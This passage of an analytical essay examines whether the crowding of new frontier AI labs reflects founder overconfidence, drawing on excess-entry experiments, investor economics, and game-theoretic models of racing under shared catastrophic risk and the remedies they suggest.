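By Etzioni's figures, investors put about $30 billion into twelve labs with a combined valuation of about $127 billion, so they own roughly 24% of them. If eleven labs return nothing, the twelfth must be worth about $127 billion for the investors as a group to get their money back, and about $1.3 trillion for them to earn the tenfold return that early investors seek. If a $1.3 trillion company is the only possible success, investors break even on average when there is a 10% chance that one of the twelve becomes it. (This ignores later funding rounds, which would raise the cost and shrink the early investors' share.) Whether the investment is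 worthwhile therefore depends on whether the chance is above 10%, which cannot be worked out from the number of labs.

A long list of failed labs would not show excess entry. Etzioni cites a study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but the group as a whole created over $100 billion of net value for shareholders.

The rewards rise steeply towards the top, as they did in the experiment. Joshi and colleagues calculate that general-purpose frontier labs account for 93.6% of the $1.68 trillion combined valuation of private AI labs, and almost all of that belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. But Safe Superintelligence reached its $32 billion valuation without competing. It has released no model, product or paper in over two years, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, whereas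 subjects in the experiment had to take the quiz before they could collect a prize.

### Who pays for losing

The analogy is weakest on whose money is at risk. A losing entrant in the experiment gave up $10 that she could have kept, but when a neolab fails, its founders mostly lose other people's money.

In the earlier break-even example, a player with $12.50 to win and $10 to lose needed about a 44% chance of placing. If someone else covers $9 of the loss, she needs only

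1 / (12.50 + 1) ≈ 7%

A founder in that position can enter while believing, quite accurately, that she will probably fail.

Founders have several such protections against failure. Axios reports that they increasingly sell some of their own shares to investors well before the company has proved itself. They can also return to their former employers. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three members of Thinking Machines' founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, later rejoined OpenAI, which is one of the companies that Thinking Machines set out to beat.

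These researchers still give up money by founding a lab, because they could have earned enormous salaries elsewhere. Kate Clark's January 2026 Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026), reported that the largest technology companies were offering some AI experts more than $300 million. But a founder who can accept such an offer after a year or two gives up only part of that money.

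Investors bear most of the loss, so any error may be theirs. They too have some protection. Many hold a liquidation preference, which entitles them to recover their original investment before the founders receive anything if the lab is sold, though this is worth little if the lab runs out of money. Investors can also back several labs. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs to miss the frontier and hopes that the one that reaches it will pay for the rest. Unlike a quiz player who expected most entrants to lose but entered anyway, an investor with shares in a dozen labs doesn't have to believe that any particular one is an exception.

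### Timing and feedback

The subjects chose simultaneously whether to enter, whereas AI labs have entered one after another. Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, Murati's company followed in February 2025, and Dean's in August 2026. The following month, another group of former DeepMind researchers was in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Noeri launched in November.

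Late founders can see how many rivals they will face, so underestimating that number is an even less likely explanation for their entry than it was in the laboratory. Overconfidence could still explain it, but the prize may also have grown. According to Benaich, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion by late summer 2026, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. Given those figures, someone who rejected the gamble in 2024 could reasonably accept it now.

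Camerer and Lovallo also withheld all results until the last decision, so weak quiz players had no warning that they ranked low. Labs that release models learn their rank almost at once. Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, placed thirteenth of roughly a hundred on the Artificial Analysis index. Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October 2026, when fifth place required 54.

Some labs do not get this warning. Safe Superintelligence releases nothing, and a ranking of language models would show little of AMI Labs' progress. These labs are in much the same position as the original subjects. Feedback may not change much for the other labs either, since it had little effect on the players in Moore and Cain's experiment. A lab whose first model ranks thirteenth can reasonably say that its second will be better.

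### Founders who have won before

The labs resemble the experiment most closely in self-selection. Neolab founders have won the kind of tournaments that Camerer and Lovallo expected to make winners overconfident. Roughly four fifths of the founders in Etzioni's table hold doctorates, mostly from a handful of universities, and many then got jobs at the most selective labs and led famous projects there. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist.

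The labs fit the idea of reference group neglect better than Danková and Servátka's volunteers did in one respect, because neolab founders really are stronger than the average AI researcher. Their distinguished records are good evidence of how they compare with the profession, but provide very little evidence of how they compare with each other, since those records are similar.

It is unclear whether founders overlook this, since the same careers would lead a rational person to expect to do well. Succeeding also takes more than a good research record. A lab must secure computing power and keep its staff, and a researcher may judge her ability to invent an algorithm correctly but overrate her ability to run a company.

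### An unusually hard task

Building a frontier model is among the hardest commercial tasks. Difficulty discourages entry, so if nothing else influenced the decision to enter, we would expect too few AI labs.

One of two ways to reconcile that prediction with the crowd of labs is Cain and colleagues' account of self-selection. Even if thousands of researchers doubted that they would beat OpenAI, a few dozen who overrate themselves would be enough to fill the field.

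The other explanation is that the task has not seemed hard to these people. A researcher who has helped to train a leading model has done well at the closest thing to a practice test, and may overplace herself as Moore and Healy's students did after easy quizzes. The first steps of founding a lab have also been easy for anyone with the right background. The PhD student Ben Spector had no product idea or conventional pitch when investors backed Flapping Airplanes, which went on to raise $180 million. If founders judge the contest by how easy it is to enter, they will behave like the players who crowded into the easy quiz.

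If the first explanation is right, founders know that the task is very hard but think they are exceptional. If the second is right, they underestimate how hard it is. No one has published the measurements needed to tell which is correct.

### What founders and investors say

Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who raised $50 million for the neolab Inception, told Clark that "we are so uniquely positioned to go after this". Spector said that small teams of brilliant young people are the kind of organisation that wins. In the same article, Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, predicted that the "vast majority" of neolabs would never cross the technical gap they faced.

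These remarks come from different people, and only together do they resemble the 1999 result, in which entrants expected the group to lose money and themselves to profit. Ermon and Spector did not predict that their rivals would fail, and Garg was not claiming to be an exception. To show the pattern, one founder would have to predict both that the labs as a group will lose money and that their own will profit. Ermon also said "It's now or never", which is a reason to enter quickly even for someone with modest hopes.

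Not all founders sound so sure. On a podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said only that some ideas seemed promising and worth investigating. He did not promise a breakthrough, a product or revenue.

Remarks like these are weaker evidence than the paid forecasts in the experiment. A founder who speaks to a newspaper is also speaking to investors and potential employees, and she may lose both if she puts her chance of success at 5%. If she is wrong, she faces no penalty for years. "Uniquely positioned" is also not a probability, so no result could prove it wrong.

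### The belief that one's own lab is safer

Some founders were motivated by safety, which has no counterpart in the experiment. Anthropic grew out of disagreements at OpenAI over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence as a company with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

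A founder may start a frontier AI lab even if she expects to lose money, because she thinks the world will be better off with her lab in it. Profit and loss then cannot show whether she made a mistake. Camerer and Lovallo's subjects could affect only their own and each other's earnings, so the experiment did not measure this kind of belief.

The belief that a lab is safer than its rivals is easily confused with the belief that its entry makes the world safer. The first is a claim about rank and is open to overplacement, since only one lab can be the safest by any given measure (though labs that define safety differently may each come first by their own definition). The second does not depend on rank. It could be true of several labs at once, or of none, if every new competitor pushes the rest to move faster, so even the most careful lab in the industry could do harm by joining it. Evidence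 that people overrate their quiz scores is relevant to the first belief but has little bearing on the second.

### How to test the analogy

The direct test would be to ask founders the same question, such as how likely their company is to have one of the three best models on a named index at the end of 2030, and add up the answers. Exactly three companies can succeed, so accurate estimates for all companies must add up to three.

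Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have an 80% chance of keeping one of three places. Together they would be expected to keep 2.4 places, leaving 0.6 for everyone else. If 12 neolabs shared that remainder, their average chance would be 5%. If each of their founders estimated a 25% chance, the estimates would add up to three places, five times the 0.6 available. This would show that the founders were overestimating their chances as a group, but not which of them were wrong.

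The founders' answers should be confidential, and they should be paid for accuracy. One rule would charge each founder the square of the difference between her stated chance and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A founder who privately believes that her chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 if she says so and 0.25 if she says 50%, so exaggerating costs her money. Only large sums would matter to people this rich, so confidentiality is the more important safeguard.

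A second question, in two parts, could test for reference group neglect. Founders would estimate their chance of doing better than a typical senior AI researcher who started a lab, and then their chance of doing better than a named neolab picked at random. A founder who allows for the strength of the field should make the second estimate clearly lower. If the two estimates are nearly the same, she is probably still comparing herself with her former colleagues.

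Researchers should put both questions to people who considered founding a lab and decided against it, as Moore, Oesch and Zietsma did with would-be entrepreneurs. If those people are as optimistic as the founders, a difference in confidence doesn't explain why only the founders entered. Inferring beliefs from entry is difficult mainly because a founder who judges her chances accurately may still enter if she has little to lose or likes betting on herself. Asking founders directly about their chances would avoid this problem.

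## Explanations of crowding that do not need overconfidence

Founders who judge their chances accurately may still start labs that will probably fail, if the prize is large enough. Suppose that 40 labs spend $1 billion each and that one prize is worth $200 billion. A lab breaks even on average when

*p* × 200 = 1

so it needs only a 0.5% chance of winning. The 40 chances add up to 0.2, which means that every lab can break even on average although there is an 80% chance that nobody wins. If one of the labs is certain to win, the average chance is 2.5%. In that case 39 labs fail, and the industry as a whole still makes $160 billion.

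Camerer and Lovallo's random rounds controlled for this kind of bet, but no such comparison exists for AI labs. The decision researchers Hogarth and Karelaia point out in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* that the lottery explanation is hard to disprove, because almost any amount of entry can look rational afterwards. If a $200 billion prize seems too small to justify the number of labs, someone can assume a $1 trillion prize instead, which lowers the chance of winning that each lab needs to 0.1%.

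Founders' beliefs are better evidence, since people who knowingly buy a lottery ticket expect to lose. Ordinary entrepreneurs do not expect to lose. In the survey where 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, only 39% gave businesses like theirs such good odds. The lottery explanation predicts low answers to both questions. It fits investors in neolabs better, since Radical Ventures openly expects most of the labs to miss the frontier.

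### Unbiased but imperfect judgment

Entrants can also disappoint when people judge themselves correctly on average. Suppose skill has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each potential founder gets a signal equal to her skill plus random noise with the same variance. The signals are right on average, but half of their variance is noise, so the best estimate of a founder's skill is half her signal. A founder with a signal of 1.5 has an expected skill of 0.75.

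If success requires a skill of 1, a founder who takes her signal of 1.5 at face value expects to succeed comfortably, but only about 36% of people with that signal are skilled enough. Someone who does the same with a signal of −1.5 underrates herself by as much, but she stays out of the market, so nobody sees her mistake.

In Hogarth and Karelaia's model, founders know how reliable their signals of skill are and enter only if they expect to at least break even. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated populations of 100 potential entrepreneurs, 50,000 times for each setting. In a market where only the most skilled 16% could succeed, 84.4% of entrants failed when the signals were worthless, though hardly anyone entered. When the correlation between signal and skill was 0.9, 8.0% failed. Even when people underrated their skill by an average of 0.9 standard deviations, 22.4% of entrants failed at a correlation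 of 0.5.

Hogarth and Karelaia call this failure rate excess entry, but Camerer and Lovallo measured a different kind, in which entrants lose money as a group. Founders who discount their signals properly often fail, but they don't lose money on average, because they would otherwise have stayed out. Founders who take their signals at face value can lose money as a group, through an error that closely resembles the winner's curse. This version of the explanation doesn't need a general bias, but the entrants still overrate themselves.

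Hogarth and Karelaia also object to inferring overconfidence from the gap between skill and random rounds in the 1999 experiments, because when places are few, even imperfect information about their own skill should lead more people to enter. Neither this objection nor the similar one to the general-invitation sessions explains the losses of the self-selected players, unless those players took their imperfect information at face value or overrated themselves in some other way.

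The signals are probably weak in frontier AI, since few neolab founders have run a frontier lab before. The simulations suggest that entrants misjudge themselves most when signals are weak. In the small market, entrants who failed had overestimated their skill by 3.6 standard deviations when signals were worthless, compared with 0.9 when the correlation between signal and skill was 0.9. Investors who back the researchers with the best records face the same problem, because an outstanding record is usually partly due to luck.

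### Shared danger

A lab may also compete because it fears what its rivals will build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove its chief executive. This is Russell's opinion, not testimony from the company heads.

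*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The model assumes that arriving first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

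If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed to keep ahead of the others. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. At a critical number of firms, this danger reduces the expected value of achieving AGI to zero for each firm. Beyond that number the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a rival's catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

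Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a lab and a catastrophe costs it 100. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a lab with no rivals would not build AGI, because the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

Now suppose that a rival is going to build AGI at that risk anyway. Staying out is worth −20. Joining, with an even chance of beating the rival and no change in the risk, is worth

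0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −16

Joining is bad, but it is better than staying out.

The answer changes if the newcomer adds to the danger. In this example, joining stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk above about 24%. A founder who wrongly believed she had a 90% chance of beating the rival would accept a risk of up to about 27%, so overconfidence can make a dangerous race more crowded.

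In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan draws a stronger conclusion from a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe brings both players the same loss, whoever causes it. That loss cancels out when a player compares acting with waiting, so a worse catastrophe deters neither player. The same is true in the example if joining adds no risk, since joining would still be better by 4 if the loss were 1,000 instead of 100. But the larger loss would make a founder who expected to add some risk more cautious, and that founder would stay out if joining raised the risk above 20.4%. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a severe enough catastrophe does make restraint stable, provided the players choose before the race begins.

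### Prizes, numbers and waiting

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimated how much of the labs' hurry comes from the prize and how much from neglect of the shared danger. In the model, three labs each choose a constant share of computing power for capability research, while their safety effort stays fixed. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

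In the model, labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it removed 0.25 points of hazard. These are close to percentage points of risk when the risk is small. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so the month would have to remove three times as much hazard, or 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

The results cover the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

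| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so they are not findings. If the model starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule reduces that chance to about 4%. The prize then accounts for 44% of the difference between racing and coordination instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

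In Gan's model, a catastrophe reduces a lab's stake to zero but no lower, so labs do not race at negative expected value, whereas they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan's labs hurry mainly because they want to win. The model also takes the number of labs as given, so it can explain why existing labs move fast but not why a dozen new ones have joined them.

More competitors can make such a race less dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the risk depends only on the least cautious player, and that looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger. In this model, when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, two rivals behave more recklessly than a larger group, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. The gain from a small advantage is proportional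 to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) argue in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even produce too little entry. Entry in their model means deploying a technology early, not founding a company. Two firms each choose between deploying now and testing privately first. Their technologies carry related risks, the first firm to deploy keeps more than half of the market, and a firm can withdraw a technology that proves unsafe. If private tests are reliable, the fear of losing customers can push both firms to deploy too soon. If the tests are unreliable and the risks are closely related, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens.

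Because this model allows for withdrawal, it describes faulty products better than human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the first firm's mistake. But the same incentive to wait could apply to founding a lab, since a newcomer can let others spend billions finding out which methods work. The arrival of so many neolabs suggests this incentive has been too weak to keep them out.

### Behaviour after entry

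*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave once they are in a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

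The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected units each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
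| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 |

Two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each, so when the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did not lower the pair's expected earnings. In the other two conditions, players chose Unsafe more than half the time, although both would have earned far more if they had always chosen Safe.

The main analysis of 338 participants did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and neither did a player's general willingness to gamble. In later, exploratory analyses, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After two safe choices, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe,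 but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113).

Every player had one rival and had to compete, so the experiment cannot show why people enter. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so people raced even without a shared danger. This fits Gan's emphasis on the prize, but the experiment did not test the reasoning that Dziuda described.

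### Harm to outsiders

Camerer and Lovallo measured only what entrants gained and lost. An AI lab can also affect people who never chose to compete, and its profit is a poor guide to whether it helps or harms them. Suppose a lab costs $1 billion and returns $1.2 billion on average, but adds one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The lab makes an expected profit of $200 million and causes an expected loss to the world of $10 billion. A lab that loses all its investors' money may still benefit outsiders, for example by publishing useful research or forcing its rivals to lower their prices.

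Liability can make a firm consider outsiders. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues derive the amount that would align its interests with society's:

liability = harm / (1 + *C*)

Here *C* is the benefit to consumers as a multiple of the firm's profit. If customers gain twice as much as the firm does, and an unsafe product would cause $12 billion of harm, the firm should be liable for $4 billion. Charging it the full $12 billion would make it too cautious, because it already ignores the benefit to its customers. With two firms, however, competition for customers can still lead them to deploy too early. A company also cannot pay damages after human extinction. Tan replies that liability would still deter careless deployment, because a developer cannot tell in advance whether humanity would survive a failure.

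### Different causes, different remedies

If founders misjudge their ability, better information should help. It would have to be about their actual skill, since asking people to think about their rivals did not reduce crowding in Cain and colleagues' experiment. Telling founders to be less confident could do harm, because some who would have succeeded would stay out. In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulation of a small market, more reliable signals reduced failures and cut the share of people who wrongly stayed out from 15.9% to 10.4%.

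Information would not deter founders who already know they are making a long-shot bet on a large prize. A government that wanted fewer such founders would have to make the bet less attractive, for example by requiring the winner to share the prize. Tan recommends this for the shared-danger problem too, because a lab that would receive part of a rival's winnings has less reason to rush.

When the danger is shared, even a perfectly informed founder may enter, and a lab that slows down alone achieves little. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's commitment to slow down, because in their model rivals also slow down when that commitment is credible. A rule that binds every lab does not depend on whether any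 lab's promise is credible.

Current policy includes no such rule. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but is voluntary and does not limit speed. Gan calculates that even if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing would still have a 54% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 4% under a common rule on research. A limit on speed would be harder to enforce, since a lab that secretly broke it would gain a lead, and an agreement between competitors to slow down may conflict with competition law.

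Labs' attitudes to binding rules give some evidence of their motives. A founder who races only because others do should welcome a rule that slows everyone, while one who is sure of winning has less reason to. But an established lab may also support regulation because it makes entry harder for newcomers.
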